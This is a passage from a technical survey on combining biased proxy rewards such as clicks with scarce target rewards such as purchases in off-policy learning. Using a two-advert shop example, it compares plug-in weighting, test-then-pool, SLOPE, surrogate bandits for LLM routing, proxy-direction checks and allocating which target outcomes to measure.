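For a designer who cares only about the target ($\beta=0$), the best weight on the proxies still averaged about 0.5. This average is not strong support on its own for training on the proxies, because if the weight made no difference to the policy, the best weight in each run would be random and would also average about 0.5. The comparison of target values at low observation probabilities is better evidence. The weights also depend on the units of the proxies, so 0.48 and 0.57 are not recommendations for another log.

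In the simulation, the average tuned weight is often further than $\beta$ from the average best weight. At $\beta=0.6$, the best weight averages 0.64 and the tuned weight 0.82, yet tuning reportedly gave better policies than setting $\gamma=\beta$. This could happen if the best weight varies a lot between logs and tuning partly follows that variation, which averages would not show. The policy value may also change so little with $\gamma$ that missing the best weight by 0.2 barely lowers it. The spread of the weights across runs would help distinguish these explanations, but the tables give only averages.

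On KuaiRec, the best weight falls as the log grows.

| Records in the log | Best weight | Tuned weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 16,000 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

As the log grows, the best weight $\beta$ falls from 0.72 to 0.29, which fits the theory that a large log leaves little reason to accept bias. It also falls as more targets become known, from 0.63 when the log has 20% of them to 0.43 when it has them all. The same default setting appears in three of the KuaiRec tables with best weights of 0.57, 0.63 and 0.66 and tuned weights between 0.50 and 0.59, so small differences in these averages mean little. The fall from 0.72 to 0.29 is much too large to be noise of that size.

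The tuned weight moves far less, from 0.55 to 0.43. With small logs, this is probably because the held-out scores are noisy, and a nearly random choice averages about 0.5. Noise is a less convincing explanation at 16,000 records, because the held-out part is much larger and the tuned weight is still 0.14 too high.

Resampling might explain the excess weight. If the researchers held out 30% of each log, the resampled training data would be about as noisy as a log 41% as large. Tuning on 8,000 records would then favor the weight suited to about 3,300 records, which is roughly 0.48 in the table and matches the tuned weight. For 16,000 records, the same reasoning gives 0.37, which accounts for about half of the excess. But in the simulation, resampling lowered the weights compared with a plain split, so it can't be the full explanation. A plain-split run on the large KuaiRec logs would help to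 settle the question.

Takehi and colleagues did not test HyPeR on live users, and they name an experiment in a real environment as a next step. In their logs, the chance that a target reward is missing never depends on the action or on the reward itself. This may not be true of a real log, and held-out scores would not reveal the problem, because the held-out records would be missing targets in the same way as the training records. If the shop sees a larger share of A's purchases than of B's but divides by the same probability for both, the held-out scores can wrongly favour A, just as the training did.

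## Choosing the weight by estimating the bias or by adaptive mixing

Held-out tuning takes purchase outcomes away from training, and the shop has few of them. The shop could instead train on the whole log and calculate the weight from a formula. The weight that minimises squared error depends on the bias of the clicks. The shop doesn't know this bias, but it can estimate it by comparing the clicks with the purchases it has seen.

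### The plug-in rule

The plug-in rule treats the gap between the two estimated gradients, $\hat D=\hat G_s-\hat G_r$, as an estimate of the bias. For a shop that cares only about purchases, it puts $\hat D$ and the estimated variances into the formula for the error-minimising weight:

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{(\hat V_r-\hat C)/n}{|\hat D|^2+(\hat V_r+\hat V_s-2\hat C)/n}.$$

The clicks get a large weight if the two estimates nearly agree, but that weight falls towards zero if the estimates differ by much more than chance would explain.

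In CLICKBAIT with 1,000 records, the true gap between the click lead and the purchase lead is $-0.14$, and a shop that estimated it exactly would give the clicks a weight of 0.08. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.050, and an error of that size would change the weight to 0.05 or 0.17, depending on its direction.

Most of this noise comes from the 200 known purchase outcomes. Even with unlimited clicks, the gap would have a standard error of 0.046, the same as the purchase lead. Oberst and colleagues point out that when the two estimates are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances, so estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the target.

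In CLICKBAIT, noise that makes the purchases look more like the clicks also raises the weight on clicks, which can lead the shop to the wrong choice. Suppose chance reduces B's observed purchase lead from 0.04 to 0.01. A shop using purchases alone would still pick B. But the gap has shrunk to $-0.11$, so the plug-in rule raises the weight on clicks to 0.125. The combined lead becomes $0.01-0.125\times0.11\approx-0.004$, and the shop picks A.

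If we treat the variances as known and the estimates as normal, the plug-in rule picks B 72% of the time in CLICKBAIT and 88% in ALIGNED, compared with 81% for purchases alone. Choosing between the two extreme weights on held-out data also reached 88% in ALIGNED but only 61% in CLICKBAIT, so the plug-in rule is the better of these two rules in this example.

The danger remains if the shop measures clicks in units of purchases, at 0.267 purchases per click. The CLICKBAIT gap shrinks to $-0.067$, or 1.5 standard errors instead of 2.8, so the rule is less likely to detect it. The shop then picks B 91% of the time in ALIGNED but only 65% in CLICKBAIT.

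### How much bias the plug-in rule can tolerate

No rule for combining the two estimates can have a lower squared error than the unbiased one at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues illustrate this with a "biased estimate" that is a constant chosen without looking at the data. A 1956 result by Charles Stein implies that, for a single unknown quantity, no combination of such a constant with the average of the data always has a lower squared error than the average alone.

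To reduce error when the bias is small, a rule has to move towards the proxy when the two estimates are close. But noise sometimes brings them close when the bias is moderate, and the rule then moves towards a wrong value. Stein's result is less restrictive for three or more quantities, because some rules then always reduce the total squared error. A policy gradient with many parameters could benefit from this, although no rule can guarantee an improvement in any particular parameter.

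Oberst and colleagues simulated the plug-in rule with two independent, equally noisy estimates. The rule was more accurate than the unbiased estimate when the bias was below about two standard errors of that estimate. It did worst when the bias was three to five standard errors, which is large enough to do harm but hard to detect. When the bias was very large, the rule gave the proxy almost no weight and was about as accurate as the unbiased estimate.

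The same pattern appears in the shop's problem. The break-even point is below two because the table measures the bias in units of the estimated gap's standard error.

| True gap in standard errors | Squared error relative to purchases alone |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.11 |
| 2.8 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.11 |

CLICKBAIT with 1,000 records has a gap of 2.8 standard errors, almost exactly the worst case. ALIGNED has a gap of 1.2 standard errors, and the rule lowers its squared error by 8%. If the log grew to 5,000 records, the gap in ALIGNED would reach 2.7 standard errors and the rule would raise the squared error by 16%, even though the clicks favour the right advert.

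Not knowing the bias increases the error even when there is no bias. With a gap of zero, the ideal weight on clicks is 0.72, which would lower the squared error by 63%. The plug-in rule gives clicks an average weight of 0.47 and lowers the squared error by 34%, because it counts some of the noise as bias.

Oberst and colleagues prove that, with known variances and independent estimates, the squared error of the plug-in rule is at most 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate, whatever the bias. Their more general formula gives a limit of 1.95 for the shop, well above the worst value in the table.

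They also compared the plug-in rule with four published alternatives. At the settings they chose for each method, the plug-in rule tolerated the most bias in every simulation, and no alternative beat it in both the best and the worst case. One alternative subtracts only the part of the estimated bias that exceeds a threshold. This always leaves some bias, so the extra error remains even when the mismatch is obvious.

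They recommend simulating a problem like one's own before combining anything. In their example, modelled on a blood-pressure trial with 9,361 patients, they added 100,000 simulated patients whose treatment depended on a hidden illness. The plug-in rule improved on using the trial alone as long as the illness multiplied the odds of intensive treatment by less than about 2.7. The shop could run a similar simulation with a range of click biases.

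### Testing for bias before pooling

Medical statisticians often face a similar choice when they have a small randomised trial and a larger set of outside patients. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (Lin, Tarp and Evans, 2024) describes a common approach called test-then-pool. The analyst estimates the effect from each source and tests whether the two estimates differ, then pools the data if the difference is not significant and uses the trial alone if it is.

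Its main weakness is that a small trial gives the test little power, so the analyst often pools biased data. With a test at the 5% level, the shop would likewise miss the CLICKBAIT mismatch 21% of the time. It would then give the clicks their full variance-minimising weight of 0.72 and almost always pick A.

*Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) adds that the all-or-nothing decision ignores differences in the size of the bias, and that valid confidence intervals have to account for the test. One refinement it lists is an equivalence test, which pools only if the data show that the gap is small. The default is then not to pool, and the shop has too few purchases to pass the test. To show at the 5% level that the gap is within 0.04 of zero, the absolute observed gap plus $1.645\times0.050\approx0.082$ would have to be below 0.04, which is impossible.

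Another refinement is to choose the test's threshold from the data. *Elastic Integrative Analysis of Randomized Trial and Real-World Data for Treatment Heterogeneity* (2020) picks the threshold with the lowest estimated squared error. In the simulation with two equally noisy estimates, Oberst and colleagues found that this version's worst case was similar to the plug-in rule's. But choosing the threshold also requires estimating the bias, and that estimate is noisy.

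### Selecting by overlapping intervals

Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid estimating the bias. Their method, SLOPE, adapts a principle that the statistician Oleg Lepski developed for choosing how much to smooth noisy data. It needs only the estimates, their noise levels and an ordering by bias. For the shop, the procedure would be:

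1. List candidate weights from 0 upwards, so that the bias grows and the noise shrinks along the list.
2. Calculate the estimated lead for each weight and a confidence width $c_i$, which covers the noise but not the bias.
3. Draw an interval of $\pm 2c_i$ around each estimate.
4. Go down the list for as long as some single value lies in every interval so far, and keep the last weight that passes.

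If all the intervals share a value, that value could be the true one, so there is no clear evidence of bias. The last weight then looks like the best choice because it has the narrowest interval. Once an interval doesn't overlap with the earlier ones, the bias must be large compared with the noise. The search can stop there because later candidates have at least as much bias.

Let $b_i$ be an upper bound on the bias of candidate $i$, which the analyst doesn't need to know. If each $c_{i+1}$ is at least $\kappa c_i$, the error of the selected estimate is, with high probability, at most

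$$6\Big(1+\frac1\kappa\Big)\min_i\,(b_i+c_i).$$

The 6 comes from comparing the selected candidate with the last candidate whose bias bound is no larger than its width $c$. That last candidate's estimate is within $2c$ of the truth. The selected candidate comes no earlier in the list, so its width is at most $c$. The two candidates' intervals overlap, so their estimates are at most $4c$ apart, which puts the selected estimate within $6c$ of the truth. The factor $1+1/\kappa$ allows for the best candidate coming later in the list.

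This guarantee is too weak to be useful for the shop. Su and colleagues set $c_i$ to two standard errors in their experiments, so each interval extends four standard errors on either side of its estimate. With candidate weights of 0 and 0.72, the bound is about 1.45, but the lead can't exceed 1. In CLICKBAIT, the intervals separate only if the two estimates differ by more than 0.295, and the expected difference is 0.10. SLOPE therefore almost always gives the clicks a weight of 0.72 and picks A.

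| Rule, 1,000 records | Squared error, CLICKBAIT | Picks B, CLICKBAIT | Squared error, ALIGNED | Picks B, ALIGNED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases alone | 1.00 | 81% | 1.00 | 81% |
| Plug-in | 1.16 | 72% | 0.92 | 88% |
| Test-then-pool, 5% level | 1.73 | 73% | 1.35 | 87% |
| SLOPE, weights 0 and 0.72 | 5.21 | 1% | 1.25 | 99.9% |

SLOPE works much better on the problems it was designed for, where the unbiased estimate can be extremely noisy. Su and colleagues tested it on multi-step decisions, using it to choose how many steps to reweight before relying on a fitted model for the rest. It was significantly more accurate than the only earlier selection method in 25% of 106 conditions and significantly less accurate in 16%. In one problem where the best choice was to reweight two steps, it selected two in 90% of runs with 500 recorded sequences.

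The method also needs candidates in a known order of bias. The values of a single mixing weight can be ordered this way because their bias is $\gamma|D|$, but the noise starts to rise again above a weight of 0.72. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) uses a version called SLOPE++ that requires only the ordering by bias. But if the shop had to choose between clicks and visit length, it would not know which was more biased. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* raises the same objection to using SLOPE for choosing between different kinds of estimator. If the order is wrong, a guarantee still holds, but *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) notes that it is looser.

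SLOPE estimates the value of a given policy. *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021) extends the idea to learning a policy from logged data, choosing among reward models of different complexity.

### Adaptive mixing when new rewards keep arriving

A system that keeps making decisions can adjust the weight it gives a proxy as new target rewards arrive. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies this for routing, which means sending each query to one of several language models. The reward is the answer's accuracy minus a penalty for its cost. The router receives the true reward for the model it chose, and a predictor trained on past benchmark results supplies surrogate rewards for some of the others. The surrogates therefore fill in rewards for actions not taken, whereas the shop's clicks fill in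 missing purchases for adverts it did show.

The first algorithm, CABS-C, fits one reward model to the true rewards and corrected surrogates together. For each language model, it keeps a running average of how far the surrogate exceeds the algorithm's current prediction of the reward. It corrects new surrogates by subtracting this average. When choosing where to send a query, it also considers how informative the resulting surrogates would be.

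The analysis assumes that a surrogate equals the expected true reward plus zero-mean noise of at most $\varepsilon$ and a bias that is fixed for each language model and does not depend on the query. Under this assumption, the clicks would add nothing in the two-advert example with one context, because subtracting each advert's estimated bias from its click rate gives back its observed purchase rate. With many contexts, the clicks could still show how the reward varies from one visitor to another.

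Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best model. For $K$ language models, $T$ queries, $d$ features per query and $m$ surrogates per query, and with a linear reward model, Sridhar and colleagues bound the regret of CABS-C by

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{dKT}{m+1}}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{K^2T}{m+1}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Without surrogates, the bound is $\tilde O(\sqrt{dKT})$. The first term shrinks as if there were fewer models to explore, and the second is the cost of noisy surrogates.

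The second algorithm, CABS-D, runs CABS-C alongside a learner that uses only true rewards. It mixes their choices and gradually shifts weight to whichever has the lower estimated loss. Its regret bound is the smaller of the two bounds above, plus a term for the mixing, so it should do about as well as the true-reward learner when the surrogates are poor.

The printed algorithm doesn't fully support this fallback guarantee. It estimates the loss of CABS-C partly from uncorrected surrogates, which the proof treats as true rewards. Suppose the reward-only learner always picks a model that earns 0.8, while CABS-C keeps picking one that earns 0.2 but has a surrogate reward of 0.9. When the router uses the better model, the estimated loss of CABS-C is only 0.1. Its average estimated loss equals the reward-only learner's loss of 0.2 when the worse model gets about one query in seven, so the weights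 would settle at that split and the regret would keep growing in proportion to $T$. Scoring both learners only on true rewards would avoid this.

The experiments support keeping the learners separate. On RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 language models, Sridhar and colleagues compared both algorithms with LinUCB, a standard method that uses only true rewards. They also corrupted the surrogates by lowering them for the better half of the models, raising them for the worse half and adding noise. The table gives the average regret.

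| Weight on cost | Surrogates | LinUCB | CABS-C | CABS-D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | As trained | 0.261 | 0.254 | 0.214 |
| Low | Most corrupted | 0.261 | 0.276 | 0.246 |
| Medium | As trained | 0.289 | 0.302 | 0.251 |
| Medium | Most corrupted | 0.289 | 0.325 | 0.266 |
| High | As trained | 0.283 | 0.295 | 0.244 |
| High | Most corrupted | 0.283 | 0.323 | 0.269 |

Pooling did worse than ignoring the surrogates in most rows, while CABS-D always did better. The corruption is a fairly easy test, though, because it adds a fixed bias for each model, which CABS-C can subtract. Real surrogate errors also depended on the query. Predicting them from the query's content left 5% to 13% less error than using a fixed bias per model.

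On three benchmarks, CABS-D's average reward was 7.0%, 2.3% and 0.8% higher than that of the best competing online method. Much of the benefit seems to come from a filter that keeps only surrogates predicting an unusually large difference in accuracy from the chosen model. With a low weight on cost, CABS-D's reward on RouterBench was 0.675 with this filter and 0.643 with all surrogates. The reward for linear Thompson sampling, which uses no surrogates, was 0.651.

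The shop could not get these guarantees from a fixed log, because CABS-C chooses actions partly for the information they provide, and CABS-D corrects its weights using true rewards from its own choices. The shop could still keep a purchase-only learner and a click-based learner separate and score both on known purchases with importance weights. But that is a form of held-out tuning, so it has the same noise, and there would be no new purchases to correct a mistake.

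### Which rule suits which amount of target data

The next table shows how the plug-in rule's choices change with the number of known purchase outcomes, again assuming that the shop sees a fifth of all outcomes. The normal approximation is rough in the first row.

| Known purchase outcomes | Purchases alone | Plug-in, CLICKBAIT | Plug-in, ALIGNED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 65% | 53% | 75% |
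| 200 | 81% | 72% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 96% | 98% |

In every row, the plug-in rule is worth using only if the shop thinks ALIGNED is more than about 55% likely. With 40 known outcomes, the rule lowers the squared error by 6% in CLICKBAIT and 27% in ALIGNED, but it still makes worse choices in CLICKBAIT. A shop with so little data and no outside reason to trust its clicks should use them only through the corrected estimator. With about 200 outcomes and some reason to trust the clicks, the plug-in rule is a better choice than a 5% test or SLOPE. With 1,000 outcomes, the choice among them makes little difference.

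The stricter rules need so much purchase data that the shop would hardly need the clicks. In CLICKBAIT, SLOPE would need about 1,700 known outcomes to reject the weight of 0.72 half the time. With that many, the shop would already pick B more than 99% of the time using purchases alone. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.04 would need about 2,700 known outcomes to have an 80% chance of approving an unbiased proxy.

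## Checking the proxy's direction and collecting more target observations

The weight on clicks is hard to set well under any rule because the shop knows few purchase outcomes and does not know whether it is in CLICKBAIT or ALIGNED. It can look for evidence, for instance in earlier campaigns, of whether policies that get more clicks also get more purchases. It can also choose more carefully which purchase outcomes to measure.

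### Comparing adverts instead of visitors

A common check on a proxy is whether users with a high proxy reward also tend to have a high target reward. The correlation between clicking and buying across visitors is 0.41 in both CLICKBAIT and ALIGNED, because both versions have the same overall click rate (45%) and purchase rate (12%), and every purchase follows a click. The shop therefore cannot use this user-level correlation to tell which version it is in.

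A policy chooses between adverts, so the shop needs to know the action-level correlation, which measures whether adverts with a higher click rate also have a higher purchase rate. With two adverts, this correlation is either $+1$, as in ALIGNED, or $-1$, as in CLICKBAIT.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the online marketplace Thumbtack, shows that a proxy can correlate positively with the target across users but negatively across messages. The researchers simulated five messages with average target rewards evenly spaced from 0.10 to 0.30. Their proxy was the target plus noise and a bonus that varied by message and was largest for the worst one. The rank correlation between proxy and target was $+0.77$ across users and $-1.0$ across messages, and the policy that maximised the proxy always sent the worst message. Its average target reward was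 0.10, which is 50% below choosing at random (0.20) and 67% below always sending the best message (0.30).

In a matched control, the bonuses favoured the better messages instead. The user-level correlation was almost the same, at $+0.80$, but the action-level correlation was $+1.0$ and the proxy led to the best message. The simulation shows that a strong user-level correlation does not rule out a surrogate paradox, but it does not measure how often real proxies fail, because Lee and colleagues built the first proxy to fail.

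Their example with real data is less contrived. Each action is a guess at which of seven types of forest covers a patch of land, the target is whether the guess is correct, and the proxy is a classifier's confidence in the guess. They gave rare forest types extra weight when training the classifier, which is a routine adjustment. Without the extra weight, choosing the guess with the highest confidence was 50% more accurate than always guessing the most common type. With the strongest weighting, it was 83% less accurate, and the action-level correlation fell from $+1.0$ to $-0.82$.

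At an intermediate weighting, however, the policy was already 27% worse than the fixed guess, but neither correlation revealed the failure because both were positive ($+0.21$ at the action level and $+0.32$ at the user level). One likely reason is that the action-level check averages each action's rewards over all contexts, while the policy chooses separately in each context. A shop could repeat the check separately for phone users and desktop users, but each group would have fewer purchases.

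*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) tries to check the proxy's direction by user segment. On KuaiRec, the short-video dataset, the effect on the proxy within a segment had the opposite sign from the overall effect on the target 68% of the time, compared with 13% on Criteo's advertising data. These figures overstate the problem if the effect on the target also reverses in some segments, because the proxy would have the correct sign in those segments. The experiments behind each figure were also simulated from a single dataset.

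### What five messages can show

Lee and colleagues found a possible reversal of the proxy's direction in their own deployment, a randomised test of about five push notifications. The system learned from a same-day signal, while the target was conversion within 30 days. Users with a stronger signal converted more often, but across messages the correlation between the signal and conversion was about $-0.80$. Measuring the signal over a longer period made this correlation positive.

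The confidence interval was wide, and Lee and colleagues treat the result as a warning rather than proof. Even if they had measured every average exactly, five messages in random order would give a rank correlation of $-0.8$ or lower one time in 15.

In a later test, also with five messages, the one-day reward would again have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom after 25 days. But the messages performed so similarly that the 25-day ranking was unreliable, and the system produced no overall business gain. The researchers did not randomly assign users to systems trained on different rewards, which would have directly tested whether their choice of reward helped.

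The two-advert shop has even less evidence about the proxy's direction. Its click ranking is almost certainly right, so whether clicks and purchases agree depends on which advert happens to have more purchases among the 200 known outcomes. In CLICKBAIT, the check detects the reversal about 81% of the time, but these are the same cases in which comparing purchases alone would pick B, so the check adds nothing unless the shop uses data from other adverts. With a record of past campaigns, the shop could estimate how often the advert with more clicks also sells more. This would help it judge whether ALIGNED is at least 70% likely, the point at which a weight of 0.30 on clicks becomes worthwhile.

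### Shared noise can hide a reversal

Past campaigns bring another problem. If chance sends an advert a few unusually keen visitors, both its click rate and its purchase rate rise. This makes the two rates look more closely aligned across adverts than they are. For adverts with $n$ visits each,

$$\text{observed covariance}\approx\text{true covariance across adverts}+\frac{\text{covariance across visitors}}{n}.$$

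Suppose half of a shop's past adverts had A's rates in CLICKBAIT and half had B's. The true covariance between click and purchase rates across adverts is $0.05\times(-0.02)=-0.001$, and the covariance between clicking and buying among visitors to the same advert averages 0.067. With 500 visits per advert, the noise term is $0.067/500\approx0.00013$, so the expected covariance of the observed rates is still negative. With fewer than about 67 visits per advert, it is positive, and adding more adverts with equally few visits only makes the wrong sign look more certain.

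*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) derives this decomposition for experiments at Netflix, where product changes often have small effects compared with the noise. One of its corrections pairs each user's outcome on one measure with an average of the other measure that excludes that user. A simpler method is to split each advert's visitors randomly into two halves and calculate click rates from one half and purchase rates from the other.

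In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) used such splits on 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando. The target was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. Provenzano ranked 69 candidate proxies on some of the experiments, then checked on others whether following the higher-ranked proxies had earned more profit. For the standard ranking method, the correlation between rank and profit was 0.249 when the decision and the profit figure were based on different customers. It rose to 0.562 when both were based on the same customers, so more than half of the higher correlation came from shared noise.

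In the same study, however, user-level correlation ranked the 69 proxies in much the same order as the split-sample measure did, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Correcting for shared noise tended to make the ranking worse, because profit was so noisy that only about 10% of the variation in its measured effects was real. But all 69 proxies had a positive split-sample estimate, so the archive has no clear case of a reversed proxy. The result therefore supports using user-level correlation to choose among proxies that already point the right way, but not to check their direction.

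A rank correlation also counts every reversed pair equally, though reversing two nearly equal adverts does little harm. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) instead scores a proxy by the total gain in the target that a company would have made by launching every past change with a positive effect on the proxy. It uses cross-validation to prevent the same noise from both triggering a launch and inflating the launch's measured gain.

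### The five-step protocol

Lee and colleagues make the direction check the first of five steps for judging a reward and a policy before deployment. Their protocol assumes that the old system chose the logged actions at random with known probabilities.

| Step | Question | What the log can show | What needs more than a single offline estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | Do actions with a higher proxy have a higher target? | A clear reversal, if there are enough actions | Whether training on the proxy raises the target (live test) |
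| Tool fit | Does choosing by context beat one fixed action? | A large advantage over the best fixed action | Whether a small advantage is real (live test) |
| Learnability | Can a learner find the best policy for this reward, and how fast? | Whether average rewards differ between actions | Learning speed (replay, then a live test) |
| Sound estimates | Are the intervals wide enough? | Whether the log is too small to detect the expected gain | A gain that is too small for the log (live test) |
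| Delay | When will the results be reliable? | How long the proxy and target take to arrive | How the system performs while it waits for its first rewards (live test) |

The tool-fit step compares a contextual policy with the best fixed action, because a policy can beat random choice without benefiting from context. In a simulation where context had no effect on the reward, the contextual policy still beat random choice by 11.6%, entirely by favouring actions that were better for everyone.

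In the learnability step, replay means feeding the log to a learner one record at a time and keeping only the records where the learner's choice matches the logged action. Lee and colleagues compared two rewards with the same best policy, one recorded every time and the other 10% of the time. Training on the whole log led to the best policy with either reward, but in replay the reward recorded every time was 50 percentage points ahead early on. The equal result from training on the whole log depended on its size, about 120,000 records. With 1,000 records, how often the reward is recorded matters even when the shop trains on all of them at once, as ALIGNED shows.

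The fourth step used click logs from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN. An estimate based only on a reward model had a 95% interval from 0.00438 to 0.00474, about one-twentieth as wide as the intervals from importance weighting. The true value, 0.00420, fell below this interval but within the wider ones.

The last step is to add up the delay before the first proxy arrives, the time the system takes to learn, and the time the target takes to mature. More traffic shortens only the learning time. In one simulation, a system whose reward arrived after 14 days had not settled on a good policy within 60 days.

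Passing all five steps justifies a live test but not a full launch. Lee and colleagues set no numerical thresholds because there were too few actions to support them. Their rule for the direction check is to stop if the correlation is clearly negative and otherwise proceed to a test.

### A reversed proxy can still save measurements

If the check shows a clear reversal, the shop should not train its policy to win clicks, but it can still use clicks in a corrected estimator. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* for a learner that keeps sampling actions until it is confident which is best. They simulated eight actions that the proxy ranked in exactly the opposite order from the target. The learner used only the proxy's deviation from its known average for each action, so the ranking of those averages had no influence.

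If the proxy and the target have correlation $\rho$ within each action, this correction multiplies the noise variance by $1-\rho^2$. Learning $\rho$ also takes target observations, so using the proxy made the search longer at $\rho=0$ and began to help at about $\rho=0.4$. In a test built from car-loan records, the learner had to decide which of two pricing rules earned more. Using a prediction model as the proxy, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.76 for the two rules, cut the number of customer outcomes needed by 61%, from 105,200 to 40,600.

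Those savings depend on the learner knowing the proxy's average for each action in advance. That is realistic when the proxy is a prediction model, which can score any number of past customers, but not when the proxy is clicks, because the shop has to show an advert to learn its click rate.

### Which target rewards are worth measuring

So far, the shop has known the purchase outcomes for a random fifth of its visits. Suppose it can instead choose which visits to follow up, for example by paying to match them with sales records. It sees the clicks first, so it can use them to decide which purchase outcomes would be most useful to measure.

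Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, derive the best allocation for comparing two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, that each choose one action per context. For data logged by $\pi_0$, the weight of a record in the comparison is

$$\ell(x,a)=\frac{\mathbf 1\{\pi_1(x)=a\}-\mathbf 1\{\pi_2(x)=a\}}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

Its absolute value is the record's decision relevance, which is zero if both policies would choose the logged action or if neither would. It is largest for actions that the policies disagree about and that rarely appear in the log.

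The corrected estimator multiplies $\ell$ by the predicted target plus $o/p$ times the prediction error. Write $\tau(x,a,s)$ for the typical size of that error once the proxy is known, meaning its root mean square. Since $o^2=o$, the part of the variance that depends on the measurement probability $p(x,a,s)$ is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\ell^2\tau^2}{p}\right].$$

The shop wants to make this as small as possible while measuring an average share $\bar p$ of records. Let $W=|\ell|\,\tau$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

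$$\big(\mathbb E[W]\big)^2=\left(\mathbb E\left[\frac{W}{\sqrt p}\,\sqrt p\right]\right)^2\le\mathbb E\left[\frac{W^2}{p}\right]\mathbb E[p]=\bar p\;\mathbb E\left[\frac{W^2}{p}\right].$$

The variance term is therefore at least $(\mathbb E[W])^2/\bar p$. It reaches that minimum when $p$ is proportional to $W$:

$$p^*(x,a,s)=\bar p\,\frac{|\ell(x,a)|\,\tau(x,a,s)}{\mathbb E[|\ell|\,\tau]},$$

provided that no probability exceeds 1. The shop should measure a target in proportion to its decision relevance times the uncertainty that remains after seeing the proxy. If it had to decide before seeing the proxy, it would have to replace $\tau$ with its root mean square over the possible proxy values. The variance would then be higher whenever the proxy affects how uncertain a relevant target is.

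### Choosing 200 visits to follow up

In CLICKBAIT, the shop compares "always A" with "always B" and has shown each advert half the time, so every record has a decision relevance of 2 and only the remaining uncertainty varies. Visitors who did not click did not buy, so following up on them adds no information. After a click on A, the chance of a purchase is 0.20 and the typical error is $\sqrt{0.20\times0.80}=0.40$. After a click on B, the chance is 0.35 and the typical error is $\sqrt{0.35\times0.65}\approx0.48$.

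| Visit | Share of the log | Typical error | Share to measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click on A | 25% | 0.40 | 41% |
| Click on B | 20% | 0.48 | 49% |
| No click | 55% | 0 | 0% |

This method still uses 200 measurements per 1,000 visits. With an accurate prediction model, the standard error of the difference in purchase rates falls from 0.042 to 0.029, and the shop picks B about 92% of the time instead of 83%. The shop would need to measure about 450 randomly chosen outcomes to do as well. Choosing which visits to measure before seeing the clicks would be hardly better than choosing at random, because the average uncertainty is nearly the same for both adverts.

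In ALIGNED, the same approach picks B about 91% of the time. The clicks help whether or not they favour the right advert, because they identify the visits whose outcomes are uncertain.

The shop can safely skip measuring visits without clicks only if those visitors never buy. If some do, it would miss all of their purchases, and no reweighting could recover them. To guard against this, the shop could set each visit's measurement probability to a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on the uniform 20% and the rest on the optimal allocation. It would then measure 5% of visits without clicks and still pick B about 90% of the time.

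Once the shop has more contexts, it matters whether an observation could change the choice of policy. If both policies would show B to weekend visitors, data on weekend purchases can't help the shop choose between them, however uncertain those purchases are. The shop can use the whole budget on weekdays.

### The Audited Surrogate Bandit

Lee and Kosorok build the allocation into a learning system called the Audited Surrogate Bandit. It is an online method that chooses actions and updates its policy as it runs, so it cannot recover targets missing from an old log. For offline learning, it can guide how the next log is collected.

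The system keeps a weight for each of $N$ candidate policies. In each round, it does the following:

1. It sees the context and draws an action from the weighted mix of policies, with some random exploration.
2. It sets a provisional measurement probability in proportion to the action's decision relevance. With many policies, this is the largest relevance in any comparison between one policy and the mix.
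3. It sees the proxy, and raises or lowers the probability according to the predicted size of the remaining error.
4. It either measures the target or does not, and updates the policy weights with the corrected reward $\hat q+(o/p)(r-\hat q)$.

A separate rule paces the measurements so that the system uses exactly its budget of $m$ over $T$ rounds. With $K$ actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors other than $\log N$, its regret relative to the best candidate policy is at most of order

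$$\sqrt{KT\log N}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{T/m}\Big).$$

Measuring 3% of targets makes this bound about 3.4 times as large as it would be if all targets were measured. The bound holds even if the prediction models are wrong, because the correction keeps the reward estimates unbiased. Lee and Kosorok also prove that no method can avoid the $\sqrt{T/m}$ factor in the worst case. In their worst case, the proxy never changes, so these results do not show how much a useful proxy helps.

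A different example isolates the value of seeing the proxy before deciding whether to measure the target. There are two actions, and the proxy equals 1 with probability $1/(2m)$ under either action. When the proxy is 0, the target is always one half. When the proxy is 1, the target is 1 for the better action and 0 for the other. The proxy alone never shows which action is better, but it does show when measuring the target would.

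A system that sees the proxy first can wait for a 1, measure that target and choose correctly from then on. Its expected regret is at most one half. A system that has to decide beforehand makes an average of at most $m\times1/(2m)=1/2$ informative measurements, so at least half the time it makes none. It then picks the wrong action half the time, at an average cost of $1/(2m)$ per round. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least

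$$T\times\frac12\times\frac12\times\frac1{2m}=\frac{T}{8m}.$$

With 100,000 rounds and 100 measurements, that is 125, against one half.

### How the method performed

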